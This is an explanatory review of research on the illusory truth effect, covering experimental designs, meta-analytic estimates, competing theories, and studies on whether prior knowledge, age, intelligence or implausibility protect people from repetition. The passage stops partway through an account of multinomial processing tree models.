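# Why repeated claims seem true even to people who know better or have been warned

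## What is the illusory truth effect, and what explains it?

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. The experiment that first demonstrated it included the statements "The thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent. Most people have no firm view on either and would have to guess. If they had read one of them two weeks earlier in a long list of other trivia, they would on average rate it as somewhat more likely to be true, even though nobody had given them an argument for it. This applies to the capybara statement as much as to the one about the thigh bone.

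Psychologists have studied the illusory truth effect since 1977, mostly with trivia. They have also found it with news headlines, rumours and marketing claims, and in people aged 5 to 80. Research increased after 2010, partly because the effect offered one explanation of how people come to believe misinformation.

### The standard experiment

*Dispelling illusions of truth* (Henderson, 2021) describes the design that nearly all of this research uses. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a list of statements, usually half true and half false, and obscure enough that few participants will know the answers. Some experimenters ask participants only to read the statements, while others set a small task, such as rating how interesting each one is, to make sure participants take them in. The test phase follows immediately or after a delay of up to several weeks. Participants see the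 old statements randomly mixed with new ones and judge how true each is, either on a scale or as "true" or "false". The illusory truth effect is the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

The difference in ratings between repeated and new statements shows the effect of repetition only if the repeated statements were no more believable to begin with. Researchers address this by choosing at random which statements to repeat. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020), a computer randomly selected 20 of 40 statements to show each participant, who then judged all 40. Each statement was repeated for some participants and new for others, so differences in plausibility average out over many participants.

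Much of the evidence on the illusory truth effect concerns statements that people had seen only minutes before. In *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, Lesche and Stump (2026) pooled the raw responses from 59 studies. In the running version of TED, a participant typically judges about 63 statements, and three quarters of the test phases take place on the same day as the exposure phase, on average less than four minutes after it.

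In the original experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked participants in three sessions, two weeks apart, how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sport, the arts and similar fields, and were plausible but not things that most college students would know. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, quote one false example: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Some statements appeared in every session and the rest appeared only once. Ratings for the repeated statements rose from session to session, whether they were true or false. Ratings for the others did not change, which rules out the possibility that people simply give higher ratings with practice.

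A design like this one allows two measurements, which Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, call the within-items and between-items criteria. The within-items criterion is how much a statement's truth rating rises from the first encounter to the second. The between-items criterion is the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements in the test phase. Most recent studies use the between-items criterion, which has a practical advantage. A within-items measure requires people to judge truth on first reading, and that judgement changes how they respond later.

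The between-items measure depends on contrast. Lesche and Stump note that the effect appears reliably only when easy and difficult statements appear together, so a list made up entirely of repeats may show no effect. Few experiments have given one group only old statements and another only new ones, so it is hard to say how widely this limit applies.

### How large the effect is

Experimenters use six-point scales, sliders and yes-or-no buttons, so their results cannot be averaged directly. A standardised effect size puts them on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Suppose new statements average 3.5 on a six-point scale, repeated ones average 3.8, and the standard deviation is 0.8. The standardised effect is then 0.3 divided by 0.8, or about 0.37. Cohen's d is the common version, and Hedges'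 g adds a small correction for small samples. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 puts the average repeated statement above roughly 64% of the new ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

That figure is the best current estimate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants, all on the between-items criterion. After a correction for small-study effects (discussed below), the estimate was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Many of the original articles left out numbers needed for the calculation, including 136 standard deviations, so the team estimated them. Using the lowest or highest values found elsewhere in the literature instead changed the result only slightly, to between 0.35 and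 0.44.

The effect is modest in everyday units. In the pooled TED responses, repetition raised truth ratings by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half a point on a six-point scale. When participants had to choose between "true" and "false", repetition multiplied the odds of "true" by about 1.8, raising the chance of a "true" answer for a typical statement from around 50% to around 65%.

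The earlier meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues, covered 51 studies published up to 2006. It put the within-items effect at 0.39 and the between-items effect at about 0.5. The newer estimate of 0.37 is comparable to the between-items figure and is roughly a quarter smaller. Differences in how the two teams dealt with publication bias probably explain much of the gap.

Researchers are more likely to write up statistically significant results, and journals are more likely to publish them. A small study gives a noisy estimate, so it tends to reach significance only when it overestimates the true effect. If the small studies with lower estimates go unpublished, the published estimates will be too large on average. The usual check is a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Without bias, the small studies scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Ye and colleagues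 found a lopsided funnel, with many imprecise studies showing significant positive effects and few showing null or negative ones, and a formal test gave strong evidence of asymmetry (t = 9.77). They also cite a review by Henderson and co-authors in which 96% of the studies had reported significant results, a suspiciously high share for a literature with so many small samples.

Dechêne and colleagues reported that their funnel plot looked symmetrical. Henderson objected that they had not printed the plot or supported it with a formal analysis, and correctly predicted that a corrected estimate would be lower.

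The 2026 work corrects for small-study effects with a method called PEESE, which fits a curve relating each study's effect to the square of its standard error and uses it to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. PEESE is less accurate when the true effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here, and small studies can have larger effects for reasons other than bias. The estimate of 0.37 therefore deserves less confidence than its narrow interval suggests. An illustrative analysis on TED's website gives a much higher figure, g = 0.70, but it uses only the 26 publications with open data and doesn't correct for small-study effects, and the site describes the sample as biased.

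Ye and colleagues estimated how much the true effects vary between studies and between conditions of the same study. Adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one setting in five would show no effect or a reversed one. Some of this variation comes from experiments in which participants had signs that particular statements were false. Some may be an artefact of standardising the effects, since studies with more widely spread ratings reported smaller ones. The study features that the team could code together explained only about 37% of the variance between studies.

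The type of statement explains some of the remaining variation in the effect, which was 0.41 for ordinary statements and 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller for headlines because researchers had not chosen them for their ambiguity, and because the look of a social media post may put readers on guard. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements, spoken and written statements, or online and laboratory studies. Nearly all of the research comes from Europe and North America, so it is unclear how well the effect holds elsewhere.

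The size of the effect also varies between people, more than it does between statements. On rating scales, the TED analysis gives an average boost of 0.08, with a standard deviation between participants of 0.10. These figures imply that perhaps a fifth of participants would get no boost from repetition or would rate repeated statements as less true. The average effect is therefore a better guide to groups than to any one person.

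### From frequency to familiarity

Hasher and colleagues thought that people use frequency to judge whether a claim is true. People are good at registering how often things happen, and without better information they might treat a plausible claim they keep encountering as probably correct.

A rival explanation appeared within two years. Henderson recounts a 1979 study by Bacon, who found that truth ratings depended less on whether a statement had appeared before than on whether participants thought it had. On this recognition account, a repeated statement should gain little if the reader fails to recognise it. Begg, Armour and Kerr broadened this account in 1985. Their participants first heard only topics, such as a hen's body temperature, and later judged full claims, such as that the temperature of a hen's body is about 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Claims on the familiar topics seemed truer,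 although participants had not heard the claims themselves in the first phase.

This result challenges another explanation, which draws on an idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. According to *Illusory implications*, Gilbert proposed that people at first believe any idea they entertain, and that disbelieving it takes a further step. If so, people in the exposure phase might believe what they read, and some of that belief would last until the test. This may explain part of the effect, but reading a bare topic also raised ratings, even though a topic contains nothing to believe or disbelieve.

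A related suggestion is that people remember a claim but forget where they met it, and so mistake the second encounter for independent confirmation. That may happen after a few weeks. But it cannot fully explain the effect, which also appears within minutes and in people who correctly remember reading the statement earlier in the experiment.

### Ease of processing as a sign of truth

Most researchers now favour processing fluency, the felt ease with which a person reads and understands a statement, as the explanation. On this account, reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time, and the reader notices this ease, if only dimly. Because the reader is trying to decide whether the statement is true, they take the ease as evidence that it is.

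If this is right, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it seem truer, even without repetition. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied how legible statements were and found that participants judged the easily readable ones true more often than those that were hard to make out. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the account, because the effect did not depend on repetition and so could not come from remembering a claim or counting its appearances.

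The account also explains why the effect depends on contrast. People notice ease of processing mainly when it changes, so a repeated statement feels easy to process next to a new one but unremarkable in a list of only repeated statements.

The recognition and fluency accounts also differ on what should happen when people notice that a statement is a repeat. On the recognition account, noticing should strengthen the effect, whereas on the fluency account it should weaken the effect if people discount. Discounting is psychologists' term for setting aside a feeling of ease because one attributes it to something other than truth, such as repetition. Bacon's result supports the recognition account. So, in a way, do the many studies that test people within minutes and find the effect even though many of the repeats must be obvious. People may well discount sometimes, but they plainly don't do it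 whenever they can.

The two accounts can both be true. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (Unkelbach and Stahl, 2009) treats controlled recollection and automatic fluency as separate contributions to the same judgement. More recent modelling of response times also points to several processes, which *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* summarises as a mixture of easier perception, a tendency to say "true" to repeated statements, and a faster build-up of information.

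### The referential theory

Fluency alone does not explain why people should treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom offered an answer in 2017 with their referential theory. On this view, people judge a statement true to the extent that its elements correspond to things in memory and those things fit together coherently.

Riesthuis and Woods illustrate this with the statement that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. A reader may already connect "Pan-American Highway" with "road", but probably not with "longest" or "in the world". Reading the sentence creates those links, and reading it again reactivates and strengthens them, so the elements form a coherent network. This coherence makes the sentence easier to process, which contributes to its seeming truer.

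The theory makes its own predictions. A paraphrase should make a claim seem true about as much as a verbatim repeat does, because it links the same ideas. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two, although only 16 of their 366 effect sizes involved paraphrases. A sentence that reuses a claim's words to say something incompatible with it should not seem any truer as a result. Repetition also should not increase belief in a statement whose parts do not fit together in the reader's memory.

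Riesthuis and Woods tested something close to that last prediction in three experiments with 552 participants. They turned facts into opinions by adding subjective words, as in "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", and expected this to make the statements less coherent. When participants had only sorted the statements by topic, repetition raised the ratings of opinions as well as those of the other statements. When participants had first identified the opinions as opinions, the researchers found no such rise. Identifying the statements as opinions therefore mattered more than the subjective wording itself, which neither the referential theory nor the fluency account was designed to explain.

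The present evidence makes it hard to choose between the two theories. Ye and colleagues don't choose, because the features they could code across studies don't correspond to the points on which the theories disagree. For example, repetition seemed to have a larger effect on statements shown for more than five seconds, though this result weakened under other assumptions about the missing data. The extra time could have made later reading easier or built better links, so the result fits both theories.

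### Learning what ease means

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people use fluency as a cue to truth because, in their experience, true statements tend to be easier to process. Truth is fairly stable, so people hear the same true statement many times, whereas a fact can be misstated in many ways. If people learned the meaning of this cue from experience, perhaps they can learn a different one.

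Unkelbach tested this in an experiment that first trained participants on statements in high colour contrast, which were easy to read and usually false, and statements in low contrast, which were harder to read and usually true. Participants then applied what they had learned to repetition, judging repeated statements less true than new ones. If ease simply felt like truth, a short training session should not be able to reverse the effect. However, people find it harder to learn that repetition signals falsehood than that high contrast does, and what they learn from contrast does not always carry over to repeated statements. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) also describe fluency as a cue people use because they have learned that it goes with truth in their surroundings.

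People have heard so much about fake news on social media that they may already have learned, without training, to suspect familiar-sounding claims in that one setting. Corneille and colleagues tested this idea by asking 49 participants whether each statement had "been previously used as a Fake News on the social media". Participants said yes to 52% of the repeated statements and 42% of the new ones. A larger experiment gave the same result. When a further experiment dropped the social media setting and asked people to judge statements as true or false, repetition raised judgements of "true" and lowered judgements of "false".

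The combination makes it possible to compare three views of how ease of processing affects judgement. Ease might be a pleasant feeling that strengthens any favourable judgement, it might amplify whatever judgement a person is making, or people might interpret it according to what they have learned about the setting.

| Judgement | Ease is pleasant | Ease amplifies | Ease has a learned meaning | Observed effect of repetition |
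|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rose |
| "False" | Falls or stays the same | Rises | Falls or stays the same | Fell |
| "Used as fake news" | Falls or stays the same | Rises | Rises | Rose |

Only the learned meaning fits every row. But the question asked whether a statement had been used as fake news, which partly means that it has been going around, so participants might say yes to a familiar statement whether or not they believed it. They gave this label to true statements slightly more often than to false ones (49% against 45%, a difference that could be due to chance). The experiments therefore show that repetition can make people more likely to give a statement a negative-sounding label, but they do not quite show that people who saw a claim twice came to think it false.

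### When trusting repetition is reasonable

The illusory truth effect looks less like a defect if people learn from their surroundings that familiar claims tend to be true. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue this with a formal model in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In the model, a credible source is more likely to make true claims than false ones, but is sometimes wrong. A listener who hears the source repeat a claim should believe it more.

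A stripped-down version of the model shows why. Let $\alpha$ stand for how many times likelier the source is to make any given true claim than any given false one, and let $\gamma$ be the probability that the listener gave to a claim beforehand. If the source could have made a great many other claims, then after $n$ hearings the odds that this one is true are roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \approx \alpha^{n} \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

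Suppose that $\alpha$ is 2 and the listener initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. One hearing raises the probability to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. Each repetition adds less than the one before, as earlier experiments had also found. When $\alpha$ is 1, repetition carries no information. When it is below 1, as with a habitual liar, each repetition should make the claim less believable.

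The model therefore implies that the effect should shrink or reverse when the source is bad. Orchinik and colleagues tested this online with almost 5,000 people. Participants first went through 16 news headlines three times, saying whether they would like, comment on or share each one. Twelve of the headlines were true for one group, and only four for the other. Both groups then rated 18 headlines, old and new, on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief by about 2 points overall, and by about 1.5 points less in the group that had seen mostly false headlines. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that most participants in that group showed no illusory truth effect, and some lowered their belief in headlines they had seen before. In another experiment, with 2,484 people and statements from Donald Trump and Joe Biden, trust in the speaker predicted the size of the effect better than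 anything else the researchers measured.

This is good evidence that people adjust to the quality of a source when they have a chance to see it, but it is less clear whether they do so in ordinary circumstances. Ye and colleagues found that the share of true statements in an experiment did not change the size of the effect. The findings may still be compatible, because people reading unfamiliar trivia cannot tell whether most of it is false, while people reading news headlines often have some idea. If so, the adjustment works only for readers who can already spot many of the falsehoods and therefore need it least.

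The argument also assumes, in the formula above, that every hearing is a new sign that the source regards the claim as true. But an advertiser who pays to run the same slogan forty times has given at most one such sign. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* similarly argues that relying on ease may be sensible for people who surround themselves with trustworthy sources, but that advertisers can exploit it by repeating misleading claims until consumers start to believe them. Social media can break the link between repetition and truth without anyone planning it. Corneille and colleagues cite an analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter in which false ones spread further and faster than true ones.

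The rational account also doesn't explain why repetition sways readers who already know the answer. Someone who is sure that the capybara is a rodent has much better evidence than how often they have read that it is a marsupial, so rationally, repetition should hardly affect their judgment.

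## Do people believe repeated claims more when they know the right answer?

For decades, most researchers assumed that repetition would not make a claim seem truer to people who knew the answer. Dechêne and colleagues wrote in their meta-analysis that "the only constraint seems to be that the statements have to be ambiguous". They reasoned that people who know whether a statement is true will rely on that knowledge and ignore how easy the statement was to read. Unkelbach and Stahl built the same assumption into their model, in which ease of processing affects people's judgments only when they don't know the answer. Nearly all experiments used obscure trivia, so few could have contradicted this view.

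Since 2015, several teams have repeated false statements to people who knew the right answer. Repetition raised truth ratings in most of these experiments, although people usually continued to rate the statements as more likely false than true.

### Testing what people know

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this assumption on students. They estimated what the students knew using norms, which record how many people in an earlier sample knew each fact, and a knowledge check, a quiz after the experiment that showed which of the relevant facts each student knew. They could then identify each student's known falsehoods, meaning false statements that contradicted a fact the student knew. For example, "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" is a known falsehood for someone who can name the Pacific as the largest.

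Brashier (2018), in *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan*, found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who knew better. The 42 students rated truth on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"), and nobody told them which statements were false. Statements they knew were false received an average rating of 2.77 when new and 3.12 when repeated. For statements they didn't know were false, the averages were 3.89 and 4.15, so knowing the answer did not shrink the effect.

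Even after repetition, known falsehoods in Brashier's experiment had an average rating below 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, so they were still on the "false" side. Knowledge also affected ratings far more than repetition did. Among new falsehoods, the known ones scored 1.12 points lower than the unknown ones, and repetition undid only about a third of that difference. Repetition may have made most students slightly less sure that the Atlantic isn't the largest ocean, or it may have changed a few judgements a lot. The average would rise about as much if one judgement in nine rose by three points and the rest stayed the same. Neither possibility means that the typical student came to think the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

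Fazio, Brashier and colleagues use the term "knowledge neglect" for the failure to use stored knowledge that would have exposed an error. Based on a second experiment, they also argued that people sometimes rely on how easy a claim is to process, even when they have the relevant knowledge available.

### Checking knowledge beforehand

The timing of the knowledge check is a weakness of both experiments. Random selection makes the repeated and new statements comparable. But repetition may change people's answers to a quiz at the end of the session, so if researchers use that quiz to sort the statements by what people know, the repeated and new statements may no longer be comparable.

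Because students took the quiz after rating the statements, repetition could have changed which facts the researchers counted as known. Suppose a student vaguely remembers that the Pacific is the largest ocean. The student might answer the quiz correctly after reading once that it is the Atlantic, but pick the Atlantic after reading it twice, and the researchers would then count the fact as unknown. This would remove the facts that students knew least firmly from the repeated claims counted as known, making the effect of repetition look smaller than it is. Repetition could also bias the result in the opposite direction, because a student who reads a false claim twice has more time to work out the right answer. Some facts that the student did not know when rating the statement might then count as known.

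Asking people what they knew before the experiment would not help much. PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* describes experiments in which participants more often said they had known repeated statements before the study, and very few changed their minds when asked to name a source.

Fazio (2020) solved the timing problem by testing participants' knowledge before the experiment, so repetition could not have affected their answers. Participants again rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones, even when the falsehoods contradicted facts they already knew. The earlier quiz probably reduced this difference, if it had any effect, because it made participants recall the right answers.

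Lucky guesses are a separate problem, because they can make an unknown falsehood look like a known one no matter when the quiz takes place. But guessing probably doesn't explain the effect in Brashier's experiment with 42 students. Each quiz question offered the right answer, a wrong answer and "don't know". The students gave the right answer to 37% of the questions and the wrong answer to 8%, and chose "don't know" for the rest. If guesses were equally likely to be right or wrong, about a fifth of the "known" facts could have been guesses. Repetition raised ratings of unknown falsehoods by 0.26 points, so guesses could have added roughly a fifth of that, or about 0.05 points, to the effect for known falsehoods, which was 0.35 points.

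### Age and ability

Children show the effect too. Vanderbilt University describes a 2020 experiment in which Lisa Fazio and Carrie Sherry tested 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. A cartoon character called Ruby the Robot made claims about nature, some suitable for preschool children and others for middle-school pupils. Some claims were false, such as "Potatoes grow above ground", and the researchers had told the children to expect this. All three age groups judged repeated claims true more often than new ones, to a similar extent, and prior knowledge did not protect them.

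With groups this small, the study could easily have missed moderate differences between the ages. But five-year-olds showed the effect even though they are not very good at reflecting on their own thinking, so it probably does not depend on that skill. Fazio takes the result to mean that children learn at a young age that repeated claims are more likely to be true.

Older adults may be a partial exception. The experiment with 42 students was the second of two, both published in 2017, in which Brashier and co-authors compared students with adults aged 66 to 83. In the first experiment, participants rated the truth of the statements right after the exposure phase. In the second, they went through the statements twice and rated their truth one to three days later. The table shows the average truth ratings of false statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

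| Group | Known, new | Known, repeated | Unknown, new | Unknown, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, first experiment | 3.06 | 3.31 | 3.94 | 4.17 |
| Older adults, first experiment | 2.62 | 2.72 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Young adults, second experiment | 2.77 | 3.12 | 3.89 | 4.15 |
| Older adults, second experiment | 2.14 | 2.28 | 3.57 | 3.85 |

When participants did not know the answer, repetition affected both age groups about equally. When they did know it, repetition raised the older adults' ratings by only 0.10 and 0.14 points, neither of which was statistically significant. Older people's greater knowledge alone does not explain this, because Brashier sorted the statements by what each participant knew. Brashier suggests that older adults have rehearsed and organised their knowledge better, which makes it easier to retrieve. They may also have come to rely on it more as their memory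 for recent events declined.

The evidence for this age difference is fairly weak. Older adults' ratings of known falsehoods rose slightly with repetition in both experiments, and although the rise was not statistically significant, it may still be real. A better test is whether knowledge reduced the effect of repetition more in older adults than in young ones. It did in the second experiment, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the first experiment found no reliable difference (p = 0.153). In a smaller experiment, in which 21 older adults judged statements "true" or "false", repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 48% to 60% for unknown statements and from 26% to 30% for known ones. Older adults probably use their knowledge more consistently, but these results don't establish that it fully protects them from the effect of repetition.

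Intelligent people and those who think carefully do not seem to resist repetition better than others. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in seven studies with 2,196 participants, reported in *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*. In three of the studies, they measured intelligence with either reasoning problems or a vocabulary test and found no reliable link with the size of the effect. The results were about 21 times more likely if intelligence made no difference than if it did (a Bayes factor of about 21). Measures of intuitive and analytic thinking showed no consistent link either.

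These studies are weaker evidence about known falsehoods than they might seem, because six of the seven used the usual obscure trivia. They therefore mainly tested whether clever people rely less on repetition when they are unsure. Intelligence could also affect the results in two opposing ways, since a better memory should strengthen the effect by making repeated statements easier to process, while more careful thought might weaken it. In the three studies that measured intelligence, the researchers calculated each person's effect from just ten repeated and ten new statements, so the scores were noisy and any real link with intelligence was harder to detect.

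### Claims that contradict people's views

Research on motivated reasoning suggests that people look harder for flaws in claims that conflict with something they care about, so repeating such claims might have little effect on whether people believe them. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested this with Americans who accept that humans are changing the climate. Participants read claims typical of climate scientists, claims typical of climate sceptics, and claims about the weather. After 15 minutes of other tasks, they rated the truth of these claims and of new ones on a six-point scale.

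The main analyses covered 47 people in the first experiment and 110 in the second. Repetition raised their average ratings of sceptical claims from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. The second increase took the average past the midpoint of 3.5, which did not happen with the known falsehoods in the trivia experiments. Ratings of the climate scientists' claims rose somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

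Some participants may not have noticed that the claims were sceptical, or may not have cared much about the subject, but repetition also raised ratings among those who did. In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked participants to classify each claim at the end. The claims that participants classified as sceptical had an estimated average rating of 2.46 when new and 3.14 when repeated. Among the 36 people whom a standard survey placed in its "Alarmed" category, the most worried about climate change, ratings of sceptical claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50 with repetition.

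This is reasonable evidence that disagreeing with a claim does not protect people from the effect of repetition. But disagreeing with climate sceptics in general is different from knowing that a particular claim is false. In the first experiment, half of the sceptical claims were true, so someone who accepts climate science could correctly rate those claims as true. The second experiment had only four sceptical claims, and each participant saw two of them repeated and two new. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the participants from the first experiment and more than a third from the second, mostly for failing a check meant to catch bots. The results for the "Alarmed" group are especially uncertain because they rest on 36 people and so few claims (p = 0.037).

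### Absurd statements

Even if ordinary knowledge does not protect people, some claims may be too absurd for repetition to have any effect. In 2018, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested "The earth is a perfect square" and similar statements in the first study of a larger project on fake news. Participants judged the statements equally false whether or not they had seen them before. The team took this to mean that repetition increases belief only in claims that are at least somewhat plausible.

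A year later, the same Pennycook and Rand joined Fazio in proposing a different explanation. They suggested that repetition might increase belief in every statement equally, but that the increase would be hard to see when nearly everyone is sure of the answer. Their simulation shows how this could happen. Each simulated person has an impression of how true a statement is, and answers "true" if the impression is above 0.5. Let $p$ be the average impression when the statement is new, $f$ the boost from repetition, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the impressions. If the impressions follow a bell curve, the probability that a person answers "true" to a repeated statement is

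$$P(\text{true}) = \Phi\left(\frac{p + f - 0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a new statement, $f$ is zero.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and that repetition always adds 0.2 to a statement's average impression. The share of "true" answers then rises from 50% to about 66% for a statement with an initial average of 0.5, from 2.3% to 5.5% for one at −0.5, and from 0.1% to 0.5% for one at −1. An experiment with a few hundred participants would probably miss the last increase, even though repetition has the same effect on the average impression in all three cases.

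The simulation also predicts that if the boost is the same for every statement, the visible effect should be largest for statements that about half of people call true. If the boost grows with plausibility, the effect should peak at statements that more people call true. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested this by giving 503 people 80 statements that ranged from absurd to obvious. The effect peaked at 53% "true" answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 59%.

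This is consistent with an equal boost but doesn't establish one, because the interval also includes a somewhat larger boost for plausible statements. The researchers also measured plausibility by averaging over all participants, which hides differences between them. If 15% of participants think a statement is true, it is not absurd to them, and repetition might have worked mainly on people like them.

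A finer scale might reveal an effect that the true-or-false question missed. In *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) used the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". Each of 232 participants saw eight of these statements five times, then rated all 16 on a scale from −50 ("definitely false") to 50 ("definitely true"). The average rating was −43.57 for new statements and −41.21 for repeated ones. The difference was statistically reliable but only about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and ratings of the repeated statements were still very close to "definitely false".

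Only 53% of the participants rated the repeated statements higher on average, while 28% rated them lower and 19% showed no difference. The lower ratings do not show that repetition made people more sceptical, because with eight statements of each kind, some people would rate the repeated ones lower by chance. Participants who showed no difference had an average of −49.7 for both kinds of statement, which is almost the bottom of the scale, so even 100 points may have been too coarse to register a small change in how sure they were.

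The same problem can make one type of claim look more resistant to repetition than another. Béna and colleagues had earlier found that repetition affected belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories, but participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the experiment with 36 pairs of statements that people had already rated as about equally plausible. The least plausible pairs included "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land" and a claim that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control.

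Among 296 participants, repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and that of false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between these increases narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis Bowes and Fazio had planned in advance (p = 0.061) and was just significant in another (p = 0.044). Matching the statements for plausibility therefore seems to have removed much of the gap, though repetition may still raise ratings of conspiracy theories somewhat less than those of trivia.

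This and the ratings of absurd statements make it unlikely that repetition abruptly stops increasing belief once a claim is implausible enough. The boost itself may still get smaller as claims become more absurd. Researchers can't rule this out because they can only infer the boost from answers on a limited scale.

### Are the higher ratings beliefs?

All of these experiments measure ratings, and a person can rate a claim higher without believing it in any lasting sense. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, point out that beliefs also lead people to other beliefs and influence what they do. Someone who believes that it is sunny will also think that it is daytime. On the fluency account, though, reading a false statement might only leave a trace in memory that makes the statement easier to read when a researcher shows it again and asks whether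 it is true. In that case, the earlier reading would have almost no consequences if nobody asked.

Mikell and Powell tested this by checking whether people draw conclusions from false statements they have merely read. They wrote 24 pairs of claims about history. In one pair, the false premise was "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903", which implies that the race took place during both world wars. In another, the false premise was that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. If that were so, the true claim that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003 would be false.

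Familiarity with the topic should make both conclusions seem truer. But if people reason from the premises, they should rate the claim about the wartime races as truer and the one about Columbia as less true. The prediction about Columbia matters more because greater familiarity cannot easily explain a lower rating.

In the first experiment, most participants saw the premises as part of a true-or-false quiz, while a smaller group was told that they were all facts. Both groups later adjusted their ratings of the conclusions in the directions that the premises implied. The quiz group's adjustment was about a third as large as the other group's and barely distinguishable from zero. Quiz participants may also have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Mikell and Powell therefore ran a second experiment, with 286 people, in which participants at first rated only how interesting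 the premises were, and judged all the conclusions before judging whether any premises were true. The adjustment was larger this time and clearly different from zero.

These results are evidence against the idea that repetition only makes the same sentence feel easier to process when people see it again. But participants may have remembered a premise, forgotten that it came from the experiment, and used it as though they had learned it elsewhere. Mikell and Powell also mention that some participants may have thought they were supposed to reason from the earlier statements. The researchers did not check who knew the relevant facts. People who remembered the Columbia disaster well might have drawn no conclusion from the false premise, so the results cannot show that repetition makes people believe, even weakly, a claim they know is false.

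Behaviour would be better evidence of belief than ratings, but the findings so far are mixed. In one experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who had seen invented anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who had seen them once did (2.56 against 2.18), but were no less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The higher ratings may not have reflected beliefs, or the beliefs may have been too weak to change a decision that depends on much else besides a few headlines.

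*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports that repetition made both true information and misinformation seem more accurate, and links this to people's willingness to share it. Sharing a claim requires little conviction, so a small change in accuracy ratings could plausibly affect whether people share it, although they also share things they do not believe.

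## Does knowledge or ease of processing decide the judgement?

Repetition makes people rate known falsehoods as somewhat truer, but average ratings don't show how people reach their answers. They might look for the relevant fact and rely on ease of processing only when they don't find it. Someone who could name the Pacific in a quiz might not think of it while reading that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and repetition would raise ratings only during such lapses. Or ease of processing might sometimes decide the judgement by itself, so that people don't use the fact, however well they know it.

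Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, suggest that teaching people more facts should protect them if knowledge takes priority, while warnings may work better if ease of processing takes priority. The evidence still leans towards ease, but much less firmly than it seemed to in 2015.

### How a processing tree works

Researchers can count how often people answer "true", but they can't see what led to each answer. To infer this, they can use a multinomial processing tree model, which describes a judgement as a series of forks. At each fork, a mental process either decides the answer or doesn't, with a certain probability, and every path through the tree ends in "true" or "false". In *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) explain how to predict the probability of each answer by multiplying the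 probabilities along each path, then adding the results for paths that end in the same answer. A computer then searches for the fork probabilities that bring these predictions closest to the answers people gave.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* introduced two such trees for the illusory truth effect. Both use the same three probabilities:

- K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, and so answers correctly.
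- F is the probability that a person relies on fluency, and so answers "true".
- G is the probability that a person guesses "true" when neither knowledge nor fluency has decided the answer.

In the fluency-first model, a person who reads that the Atlantic is the largest ocean relies on fluency with probability F and answers "true". Otherwise, they retrieve the right answer with probability K and answer "false". If they do neither, they guess. Two paths end in "true", so for a false statement

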